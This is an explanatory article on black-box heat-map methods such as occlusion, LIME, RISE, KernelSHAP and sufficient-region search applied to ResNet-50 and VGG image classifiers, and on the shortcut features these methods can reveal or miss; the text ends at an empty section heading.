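# Explaining ResNet-50 and VGG image classifiers as black boxes, and the shortcut features the explanations reveal

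## What are ResNet-50 and VGG, and what does it mean to explain them as black boxes?

ResNet-50 and VGG-16 are neural networks that classify photographs. Each one scores an image on a fixed list of 1,000 categories, from "goldfish" to "laptop", and the category with the highest score is its answer. VGG is named after the Visual Geometry Group at Oxford, which published its networks in 2014. A Microsoft team published ResNet, short for residual network, in 2015. Newer models have long surpassed both in accuracy, but researchers still very often use one of the two to test new methods for explaining a model's decisions.

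Such an explanation is usually a heat map (also called a saliency map or attribution map), which scores each region of an image by its importance to one output of the model. If the model classifies an image as "goldfish", the high scores might fall on the fish or on the glass bowl around it. A black-box method computes these scores using only the model's inputs and outputs. It changes the image, runs the model again, and records how the output changes.

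### ImageNet

Both networks were trained on ImageNet-1k, the subset of ImageNet used in a yearly competition. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers never published the test labels, so nearly every reported "ImageNet accuracy" is accuracy on the validation images.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the dataset by gathering photographs from Flickr and other search engines and giving each one a single label. They took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy of concepts, and picked them so that no class is an ancestor of another. The selection is lopsided, with dog breeds making up more than a tenth of the dataset.

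Each ImageNet photograph has one label, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15 to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes. One picture labelled "computer mouse" also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor and a desk. The annotators only had to confirm that the named object was present somewhere, not that it was the main subject. Since computer mice tend to lie next to keyboards, a keyboard is fairly good evidence for the label "computer mouse", and a network that uses this evidence will score well.

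### From pixels to class scores

The input to either network is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. The first layers are convolutional, which means that each holds a set of small filters, typically 3 × 3 grids of numbers, and slides them across the image. At every position, the layer multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's numbers and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then sets negative values to zero, and the next layer repeats the process on the stack of feature maps. With 3 × 3 filters, each value depends on a patch of 3 × 3 pixels after one layer, 5 × 5 after two and 7 × 7 after three, so later layers can respond to larger patterns. Pooling layers in between shrink the grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square.

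Training, rather than a person, determines the patterns. It adjusts the numbers in the filters (the weights) little by little so that the correct class gets a higher score on the training images. If the object and its surroundings both predict the label, nothing in this procedure favours the object.

The last layer produces 1,000 raw numbers, the logits, one per class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$, then

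$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all 1,000 classes. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. "Class score" can mean either the logit or the probability, and for explanations the difference is not a technicality. Take a toy model with two classes, and a photograph of a dog and a cat that gets a logit of 10 for "dog" and 8 for "cat". The probability of "cat" is 12%. Now cover the dog, and suppose that the "dog" logit drops to 7 while the "cat" logit stays at 8. The probability of "cat" jumps to 73%, although the model found no more cat in the picture than before.

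*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) generated images to maximise a class's logit rather than its probability, because a probability can rise merely because the other classes fall. *Score-CAM* (2019) uses probabilities to make its heat maps, because they can separate classes that logits don't. On a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the logit version of its map for "tiger cat" highlighted both animals, while the probability version separated them. A logit measures evidence for the cat, whereas a probability measures that evidence relative to every other class, so two heat maps of the same decision can disagree without either being wrong.

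### The two architectures

VGG-16 is the simpler design. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested the effect of depth alone by fixing the filter size at 3 × 3 and adding layers. The 16-layer version has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which a separate weight connects every input to every output. After five rounds of pooling, the network represents the image as a 7 × 7 grid with 512 feature maps, or 25,088 numbers, and the first fully connected layer links each of them to 4,096 outputs. This layer accounts for about 103 million of the network's 138 million weights.

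More depth did not keep helping, though. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one did worse, with 28.54% errors on the validation images against 27.94%. It also did worse on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. This is strange, because a 34-layer network could in principle copy the 18-layer one and let the extra layers pass their input through unchanged. Training failed to find that solution. Their remedy was to build the pass-through into the network. A block of layers computes some function $F(x)$ of its input $x$, and the network then adds the input back:

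$$y = F(x) + x$$

If the best thing a block can do is nothing, training only has to push $F$ towards zero. With these residual connections the 34-layer network reached 25.03% errors, against 27.88% for the 18-layer one. (He and colleagues also use the name "shortcut connections", which has nothing to do with the shortcut features discussed below.)

ResNet-50 has one initial convolutional layer, then 16 blocks of three convolutional layers each, and a single fully connected layer at the end. Just before the last layer, global average pooling replaces each of the 2,048 final feature maps, a 7 × 7 grid, with the average of its 49 values. This discards where in the grid a pattern occurred and greatly reduces the number of weights. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights in total, less than a fifth as many as VGG-16. It was also more accurate when He and colleagues tested both networks by averaging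 over ten crops of each image, with an error rate of 22.85% compared with 28.07% for VGG-16.

### One name, several models

ResNet-50 and VGG became the usual test subjects largely because trained copies were free and easy to get. Simonyan and Zisserman released their two best VGG networks to the public. PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework for machine learning, includes trained copies of both architectures in its image library, torchvision, which load with one line of code. Researchers kept using these networks partly out of habit and partly for fair comparison. A new explanation method has to show that it beats older ones, which is easiest on the networks the older ones used. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) tested *RISE*, a black-box method that hides random parts of an image, on both networks to make this comparison. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) called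 ResNets "the gold-standard architecture in numerous scientific publications", and *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) still used a ResNet-50.

"ResNet-50" names an architecture, a layout of layers. What the layers compute depends on their weights, which depend on how the network was trained. PyTorch's documentation for *resnet50* lists two sets of weights. The V1 weights come from a simple training recipe and closely reproduce the results of the 2015 paper. The V2 weights come from a newer recipe and are now the default. The page for *vgg16* lists only one set that can classify images.

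| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50, V1 weights | ResNet-50, V2 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 138,357,544 | 25,557,032 | 25,557,032 |
| Billions of operations per image | 15.47 | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| Final layers | three fully connected | average pooling, one fully connected | average pooling, one fully connected |
| Validation accuracy | 71.592% | 76.13% | 80.858% |

Retraining ResNet-50 to produce the V2 weights improved accuracy over V1 slightly more than switching from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 with V1 weights had. Wightman and colleagues reached 80.4% with their own training recipe, again without changing the network or adding data.

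PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) describes the changes to the training recipe. The new recipe goes through the training images 600 times instead of 90. It also softens the labels to make the network less overconfident, blanks out random rectangles in some training images, and blends pairs of images or pastes a piece of one into another. The blanked-out rectangles matter to anyone explaining the model by hiding parts of an image, because only the V2 network was trained on images with missing parts. The recipe also affects how much a network relies on shape or texture.

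A description of an experiment on ResNet-50 has to include which weights were used. Petsiuk and colleagues downloaded theirs in 2018, three years before the V2 weights existed, and Murphy and Shrestha used V2, so the two papers explain different models under the same name. Writing "default" in the code is not enough, because PyTorch warns that the default weights may change between versions. The description also has to include the preprocessing. The V2 weights come with an instruction to resize images to 232 pixels before cropping, but Murphy and Shrestha resized to 256, the V1 setting. PyTorch measured that difference at about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, so it hardly undermines their results, but PyTorch's *Introducing TorchVision New Multi-Weight Support API* warns that small mismatches like this can also reduce accuracy a great deal.

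### Treating an open network as a closed one

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access to an AI system. With black-box access, a user can choose inputs and see the outputs. White-box access gives full access to the system's internals: weights, activations (the intermediate values that the layers compute) and gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each number. Varying degrees of grey-box access fall between the two.

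The same division applies to explanations. A white-box explanation uses the model's gradients, weights or internal activations. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues is an early example. It uses one backward pass through the network to compute the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every pixel, then marks the pixels where the derivative is large. A black-box explanation uses none of these internals. Work on heat maps generally counts the class scores as part of the output. This is a little generous as a definition of black-box access, since Casper and colleagues place a model's sampling probabilities between black-box and white-box. A commercial service that returns only its top label gives these methods much less information.

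One reason to treat ResNet-50 as a black box, even though its weights can be downloaded, is that white-box methods can depend on the architecture. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of class activation mapping, which requires global average pooling right before the classification layer. The method works on ResNet-50, which has this pooling, but not on VGG-16 unless someone rebuilds the network. A black-box method runs unchanged on both networks and on future designs, so researchers can also compare heat maps across models without wondering whether the method behaved differently on each.

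Another reason to treat an open network as a black box is to practice for auditing closed ones. Casper and colleagues reported that, as of early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models had mostly received only black-box access. An open network is useful for practice because auditors can afterwards compare their explanations with what they find inside it.

Researchers disagree about how much black-box testing is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that the results depend on which inputs the auditor thought to try, and that black-box explanation methods are often unreliable. Unreliability is the more serious problem for heat maps, because they rely on the model's real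 scores for pictures with pieces missing, and a model rarely receives such pictures in ordinary use.

### Shortcut, core and spurious features

Accuracy alone does not show what a classifier relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the first test, since the moons were smaller. Classifying by shape, location or white pixel count looks equally good as long as the test images come from the same source as the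 training images.

A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops working when conditions change. In the standard example from real photographs, most cows stand on grass, so grass predicts "cow", and a network that relies on grass fails when the cow is on a beach.

ImageNet's validation images do not reliably expose such cues. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training images. A network that had learned to recognise this building could classify about two thirds of the planetarium validation images correctly, even if it could recognise few other planetariums.

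*Salient ImageNet* (2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object's definition, and spurious features as those that tend to appear with the object without being part of it. It gives fingers as an example of a spurious feature for the class "band aid". Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the class, so a canoe is spurious for the class "paddle" but core for the class "canoe".

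A feature can be a shortcut without being spurious. The façade of the planetarium in Buenos Aires is part of the object, so it is not spurious, but it is a poor guide to other planetariums. For backgrounds, the two terms usually apply together. Grass is spurious because it lies outside the cow, and it is a shortcut because relying on it fails when the cow is on a beach. Classes such as "lakeside" and "valley" are an exception, since there the scenery is the object.

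It is harder to decide whether texture counts as a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. They treat this as shortcut learning because people go by shape, which the networks largely ignored. But wrinkled grey skin is part of the elephant, not the background. Geirhos and colleagues grant that texture is a real attribute of the object and often enough to identify it, and they say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Calling texture a shortcut therefore assumes a view of what the classifier should use. Most people would want it to recognize elephants by shape, but someone sorting fabrics would want it to use texture.

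## How can a heat map be made from a classifier's outputs alone?

Black-box methods all repeatedly hide part of the image, run the classifier on the altered image, and record the class score. A mask is the pattern of visible and hidden parts. The fill is whatever replaces the hidden parts, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. The methods differ in which masks they try and in how they turn the scores into a number for each region.

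An image cut into just four cells makes these differences easy to see. Let A and B lie on the object and C and D on the background, and write A = 1 if cell A is visible and A = 0 if it is hidden. Suppose the score for the object's class is

$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.6C$$

This classifier's output depends mostly on the background cell C, somewhat on A, and not at all on B or D. Four cells allow only 16 masks, so we can work out each method's result by hand.

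### Hiding one region at a time

The oldest of these methods is occlusion, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced in 2014. It slides a square patch across the image and records how far the score falls at each position. In the four-cell image, the full picture scores 0.9. Hiding A lowers the score to 0.7, hiding C lowers it to 0.3, and hiding B or D changes nothing. The drops of 0.2 and 0.6 equal the coefficients in the formula.

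Petsiuk and colleagues ran occlusion on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 using real photographs, moving a 64 × 64 pixel window 8 pixels at a time. A window that stays inside a 224 × 224 image has 21 positions in each direction, so one heat map takes 441 runs of the network, or queries. Most of the methods below need more queries than this.

A different classifier might give 0.9 if A or C is visible and 0.1 if both are hidden. For example, a network might recognise a cow either by its head or by the grass around it. Hiding only one of these leaves the score at 0.9, because the other is still visible. Occlusion therefore assigns zero importance to all four cells, although the score depends entirely on A and C.

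Occlusion can completely miss a shortcut feature if it hides only one region at a time, because shortcuts usually accompany the object and so tend to duplicate its evidence. For example, the heat map for a cow in a meadow could show nothing on the grass, even though an empty meadow would still score 0.9 for "cow". *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) makes the same objection using a face: hiding one eye or the mouth may barely change the score, while hiding both the eye and the mouth changes it a great deal. A method has to hide several regions at once to detect these effects.

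### LIME: fitting a simple model to random masks

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) hides random sets of regions in an image and fits a linear formula to the classifier's resulting outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the method for use with any classifier, including text classifiers.

A standard segmentation algorithm first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. LIME then draws random masks. For each one it picks at random how many superpixels to keep, then which ones, and greys out the rest. The classifier scores every masked image $z$. Finally, LIME looks for the linear formula $g$ that best predicts these scores from the list of visible superpixels $z'$, by minimising

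$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's probability for the class in question, and $D$ is the distance between the masked image and the original $x$. The weight $\pi_x$ is larger for masks that hide less, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls off as $D$ grows. To keep the result readable, LIME first selects a fixed number of superpixels (Ribeiro and colleagues used ten), then fits a coefficient for each selected superpixel, which serves as its importance score.

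Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on Google's Inception network with a picture of a dog and an acoustic guitar. The network's top three answers were "electric guitar" (32%), "acoustic guitar" (24%) and "Labrador" (21%), and LIME produced a separate explanation for each. The explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which is a reasonable mistake because both kinds of guitar have one.

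If LIME tried all 16 masks of the four-cell image with equal weights, it would recover 0.2 for A and 0.6 for C on the first classifier. On the either-or classifier it would give A and C 0.4 each, finding the duplicate evidence that occlusion missed. The linear formula fits badly, though. It predicts 0.3 with both cells hidden, 0.7 with one visible and 1.1 with both, when the true scores are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. LIME also doesn't weight masks equally in practice. The smaller $\sigma$ is, the more the fit depends on images with only one cell hidden, and the closer the coefficients for A and C come to the zero that occlusion gives. Whether LIME finds a duplicated shortcut therefore depends on $\sigma$, which most readers of a heat map never see.

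Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may be unfaithful where the model is strongly non-linear, and suggest reporting how well it fits. They also point out that no pattern of visible and hidden superpixels can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole image. LIME also never revises its initial segmentation, so if one superpixel covers both the cow's legs and some grass, the heat map cannot separate them. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, give this limitation as a main reason for designing their own method.

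### RISE: averaging the scores of random masks

RISE, short for randomized input sampling for explanation, needs neither superpixels nor a fitted formula. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the expected class score given that the mask keeps that pixel. If $I$ is the image, $M$ a random mask of ones and zeros, $f$ the class score and $\lambda$ a pixel, then

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\bigr]$$

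where $I \odot M$ is the image multiplied by the mask, pixel by pixel. The idea is that masks which happen to keep an important pixel will score higher on average than masks in general.

To compute this, write the expectation as a sum over all possible masks $m$, each weighted by its probability given that it keeps $\lambda$. This conditional probability is zero for masks that hide $\lambda$. For masks that keep it, it equals $P[M=m]$ divided by $P[M(\lambda)=1]$. Since $m(\lambda)$ is itself 0 or 1, a single expression covers both cases:

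$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]} \sum_m f(I \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M=m]$$

There are far too many masks to go through, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and uses the average:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \cdot \mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

RISE makes the heat map by multiplying each random mask by the score the classifier gave the image under that mask, adding up the results, and dividing each pixel's total by the number of masks expected to keep that pixel.

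Petsiuk and colleagues make each mask from a 7 × 7 grid, keeping each cell with probability one half. They enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells so that the mask dims pixels gradually. Then they crop a 224 × 224 piece at a random position, which shifts the cell boundaries from mask to mask. They start from a coarse grid because switching every pixel on or off independently would create an enormous number of possible masks. The fine speckle could also change the score itself, because small changes to individual pixels sometimes have large effects on a network. They used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, numbers they chose by trial.

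On the first four-cell classifier, the score is 0.3 when a mask keeps A but hides C, and 0.9 when it keeps both. Each case makes up half of the masks that keep A, so A gets the average, 0.6. The same calculation gives C 0.8. B and D have no effect on the score but still get 0.5, the average score over all masks. The raw numbers therefore mean little by themselves, and only the differences between regions matter. C is 0.3 above the irrelevant cells and A is 0.1 above them, the same three-to-one ratio as in the formula.

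On the either-or classifier, RISE gives A and C a score of 0.9, and B and D 0.7. It detects both pieces of evidence because a quarter of its masks hide A and C together.

Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE to examine two mistakes by a ResNet-50 trained for PASCAL VOC, a dataset with broad classes such as "sheep", "cow" and "person", rather than the usual ImageNet model. For a photo of several sheep, the network also reported a cow. The heat map for "sheep" covered the white sheep, while the one for "cow" covered a black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but the heat map doesn't test it. For a photo of two birds, the network gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%, and most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left. In both cases the heat map showed which animal led to the mistake, but not which of the animal's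 properties caused it.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To apply them to an image, imagine starting with everything hidden and revealing the cells one at a time in random order. Each cell gets credit for the change in score when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. If $N$ is the set of all $M$ cells and $v(S)$ is the score with only the cells in $S$ visible, the value of cell $i$ is

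$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

For the first classifier, this gives 0.2 for A and 0.6 for C. For the either-or classifier, whichever of A and C appears first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.4. B and D get zero for both classifiers.

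| Cell | Additive: occlusion | Additive: RISE | Additive: Shapley | Either-or: occlusion | Either-or: RISE | Either-or: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (object) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B (object) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score of the full image and the score with everything hidden, here 0.8. Lundberg and Lee (2017) call this property local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores with this property and two others: a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit, and a feature's value does not go down if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

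The difficulty is the number of masks. A 7 × 7 grid has $2^{49}$ of them, more than 500 trillion. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP gets around this by turning the problem into a weighted linear fit, as in LIME, and sampling the masks. They showed that the fit yields exact Shapley values if it covers every mask and gives a mask with $s$ visible cells the weight

$$\pi = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\,(M-s)}$$

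For four cells, KernelSHAP gives a mask with one or three visible cells a weight of 0.25 and a mask with two a weight of 0.125. The empty and full images have infinite weight. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these two weights as constraints that make the fitted formula match both images' scores exactly. LIME favours only masks that hide little, whereas KernelSHAP gives equally high weights to masks that hide almost everything, the masks in which a duplicated cue shows its effect.

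The uniqueness proof can make Shapley values sound more objective than they are, because the values are unique only for a given $v(S)$, which depends on how "hidden" is defined. Lundberg and Lee's ideal $v(S)$ is the average score over all inputs that share the visible part. Since this average can't be computed exactly for photographs, in practice people replace the hidden cells with a fixed fill, and each fill has its own set of Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) write in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this choice is often the most consequential one in the procedure.

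### Searching for the smallest region that is enough

Another approach looks for the smallest part of the image that produces the same answer by itself, instead of scoring every region. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) calls such a part a minimal sufficient explanation. The method divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and looks for a set of patches that keeps at least 90% of the original confidence when everything else is hidden. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any one patch lowers the confidence below that threshold.

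Checking every set of patches is impossible, so the method uses beam search. It starts from several promising patches, then in each round adds one patch to each set and keeps only the best-scoring sets. An existing heat map determines which patches to try first, so the search is fully black-box only if that heat map was also made from the classifier's outputs alone.

For a VGG network, about 80% of ImageNet's validation images had a sufficient region of at most ten patches, which cover a fifth of the picture. Regions of that size taken from Grad-CAM, a white-box heat map, were sufficient for only about half of the images.

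Many images also had more than one sufficient region. With the widest search, Shitole and colleagues report an average of 1.87 regions per image for VGG and 1.73 for ResNet-50 when regions may not share any patches, and 4.51 and 3.41 when two regions may share one patch. The VGG average of 1.87 is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown, in which 79% of images have just one region under the stricter rule and only about 18% have two to four. The breakdown is safer to rely on, and it still means that for nearly one image in five, VGG could reach its answer from either of two regions that share no patches.

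The either-or classifier is a small example of this, because A and C are each sufficient alone. A heat map that colours both cells looks the same whether both are required or either one is enough, but a list of sufficient regions distinguishes the two cases.

Shitole and colleagues display such regions as a structured attention graph. The graph shows up to three sufficient regions at the top and, below each, versions with one patch removed and the confidence that remains. They tested the graphs on 60 students, who predicted which of two partly hidden images the network would score higher. Students with a graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, against 5.3 for those with a Grad-CAM heat map. Guessing would give 5, so the heat map hardly helped. The graphs took longer to read, and the test used only ten images.

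Hana Chockler, David Kelly, Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun built ReX, a tool that looks for small sets of pixels that are sufficient for the classifier's label. They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the same top label when a fixed fill replaces all the others. Because this definition uses only the label, it also suits commercial services that return no probabilities.

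*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes how ReX begins, much like the four-cell example, by dividing the image into four parts and hiding every combination of them. ReX then scores each part's responsibility, which measures how much the part contributes to keeping the label. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient alone gets a responsibility of 1. If the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each gets 1/5, and a part with no influence gets 0. ReX subdivides the parts that matter and repeats the process, then starts again from other random divisions and averages the results. Finally, it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the classifier gives the original label again.

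The explanations averaged 3 to 5% of the image, and the one for a photo of a ladybird covered less than 1%. ReX guarantees that these pixels are enough to produce the label when the rest of the image is a blank fill, but a smaller set might also work. The pixels also may not be what the network relied on in the full photo.

A sufficient region can leave out a shortcut altogether. On the either-or classifier, a search could stop at A and never reach the background. One remedy is to search for several explanations of the same image. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) extends ReX to do this, and it consistently found more explanations than the method of Shitole and colleagues. Another remedy is to look for what *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals* calls a complete explanation, a minimal set of pixels that is sufficient by itself and whose removal from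 the original image also changes the label. A alone doesn't qualify, because C would keep the score up after A is removed, so the complete explanation is A and C together.

### Grad-CAM, the white-box comparison

Most papers on black-box heat maps compare their results with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Grad-CAM runs the image through the network once and takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. One backward pass then gives the gradient of the class score with respect to each value in those maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradients within each feature map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps position by position, and sets negative totals to zero. On ResNet-50 this produces a 7 × 7 heat map, which Grad-CAM enlarges to the size of the image. Unlike plain class activation mapping, Grad-CAM also works on VGG-16 without rebuilding the network.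 Its heat maps are coarse, but it is fast and needs no masks or fill. Novello and colleagues timed a close variant, Grad-CAM++, at 0.13 seconds per image on ResNet-50, and RISE at 8.4 seconds.

### Cheaper and newer black-box methods

Novello and colleagues wanted to close that gap. Their method also blacks out random cells of a 7 × 7 grid, but it extracts more information from each query. It uses a statistic called the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) to measure how strongly the score depends on whether each cell is visible. Roughly, HSIC compares pairs of masked images. If a cell matters, two images that both show it or both hide it will tend to have more similar scores than two images where only one shows it. If the cell is irrelevant, their scores will be no more similar and HSIC is zero.

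With $p$ masks, the estimate for a cell is

$$\text{HSIC} \approx \frac{1}{(p-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$$

where $K$ is a table of how similar each pair of masks is at that cell, $L$ is a table of how similar each pair of scores is, and $H$ subtracts the averages. All cells share the same $p$ queries, and the arithmetic takes almost no time compared with running the network.

Novello and colleagues used 764 queries for a fast version of their method and 1,536 for a more accurate one. On ResNet-50, the two versions took 0.96 and 1.67 seconds per image, while KernelSHAP took 4.1 and LIME 6.5. The speed did not obviously reduce quality. Deletion measures how fast the class score falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. On both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, their method had the best deletion scores of the black-box methods they tested, though RISE did better on the reverse test, insertion.

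HSIC measures how strongly the classifier's score depends on a cell but not the direction of the effect, so a cell that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it. But it can also score pairs of cells, by taking the dependence on both together and subtracting the dependence on each alone. For a photo of a puma, the pair covering the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest-scoring single cell, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues picked this image because it showed the effect clearly, and they note that many images have no significant interactions.

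A heat map shows where the evidence is, but the viewer has to guess what it represents. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a named concept, such as "eyeglasses" or "grass". It uses SigLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to find the 50 images in a collection that best fit the concept and to locate the concept within each one. The method then hides the matching patches, typically about 7% of the picture, and measures the concept's importance for that image by the drop in the classifier's probability. The score for the whole collection is the average drop divided by the standard deviation of the drops, so a concept with erratic effects ranks lower.

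Tokas and colleagues compared their rankings with reference values obtained by hiding regions marked in the dataset. On a ResNet-18 that classified faces, the rank correlation was 0.62, against 0.32 for TCAV, an established white-box method for concepts. On photos of everyday scenes, their method's correlation was only 0.32. The comparison favours their method because it also works by hiding image content. They recognised this and added a separate test with planted shortcuts. They did not test ResNet-50 or VGG.

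A full Hide and Seek analysis took 238 seconds on an A100 graphics card, but only 6 of those seconds depended on the classifier, so explaining another classifier with the same images and concepts takes little extra time. However, someone has to think of the concept first, and it must have a location in the image, which rules out lighting, for example. Hide and Seek also hides one concept at a time, so, like occlusion, it can miss that a classifier uses grass, because hiding the grass will change nothing if the cow's head is enough for the label.

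### Choices that change the picture

Two people can run the same method on the same network and photo and get different heat maps, because every method leaves some decisions to the user. One that is easy to overlook is whether to apply the mask before or after preprocessing, which usually subtracts the average colour of the ImageNet training images. If a user applies the mask after this step and sets hidden pixels to zero, those pixels become the average colour, a brownish grey, rather than black. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which compares ReX's pixel sets across models, notes that its own fill is not necessarily black for this reason. The same thing happens in *Model Interpretation for Pretrained ImageNet Model using RISE*, a tutorial for the open-source explanation library DIANNA that applies RISE to ResNet-50.

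The map depends just as much on which class it explains. Petsiuk and colleagues explained the network's top answer for ImageNet images. Murphy and Shrestha explained the true class if its probability exceeded 5%, and the top answer otherwise. Both rules are defensible, but they can produce maps of different classes when the network misclassifies an image. With RISE there is little reason to map only one class, since each query returns scores for all 1,000. The DIANNA tutorial uses a photo of a bee and draws maps for the top five classes: "bee" at 92%, "cardoon" (a thistle-like plant) at 4%, then "fly", "dragonfly" and "garden spider". If the software scales the colours of each map separately, the map for "garden spider" will look just as vivid as the one for "bee", even though "garden spider" scored only 0.5%.

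Besides competition between classes, the choice between logits and probabilities affects how important each region appears. Suppose there are only two classes, and the correct one leads by 6 logits, 3 from each of two regions. Hiding one region lowers the probability from 99.8% to 95.3%, and hiding both lowers it to 50%. Each region accounts for half of the lead in logits, but in probabilities the pair behaves almost like the either-or classifier, and occlusion would show very little for either region. This can happen on any image where the network is very confident, so it makes sense to check the logits before concluding that a region is unimportant.

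Any fill used to replace hidden pixels can add misleading evidence of its own. With VGG, Shitole and colleagues found smaller sufficient regions when they blurred the hidden patches than when they blacked them out. They suspect that the hard edges around the black patches lowered the scores. Tokas and colleagues use a method that tries seven fills, including blur, black, white, noise and reversed colours, and keeps the one that best removes the concept according to SigLIP. This makes the choice of fill less arbitrary, but it also makes the explanation depend on a second model.

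Mask size determines the size of the features a method can find. A 7 × 7 grid has cells of 32 × 32 pixels, which are too large to separate a bird's eye from its beak in most photos. Smaller cells give more detail but need more queries, and hiding one small cell may have no measurable effect. Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE's maps were sometimes noisy, especially when objects in the image differed in size.

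Part of that noise comes from the sampling formula. RISE divides by the number of masks expected to keep a pixel rather than the number that actually do. If a classifier always returned 0.9, a pixel visible in 52% of the masks instead of the expected 50% would get 0.936 and look more important than its neighbours purely by chance. With 8,000 masks and a keep probability of one half, these errors are typically about 1%. The DIANNA tutorial uses 1,000 masks and a keep probability of 0.1, so only about 100 masks keep any given cell and the error is closer to 10%. Dividing by the actual count would remove this error without any extra runs of the classifier.

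When Petsiuk and colleagues repeated their evaluation three times on ResNet-50, the mean scores over the ImageNet validation images changed by less than 1%, but individual heat maps can vary even when the average is stable. Novello and colleagues tested individual maps by comparing each method's map from a limited number of queries with its own map from 13,000. On 100 images and the EfficientNet network, HSIC approached its 13,000-query ranking of regions with far fewer queries than RISE did. For a single image, the simplest precaution is to run the method again with new random masks and disregard any region that stands out only once.

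## How can one tell whether a heat map is right about the model?

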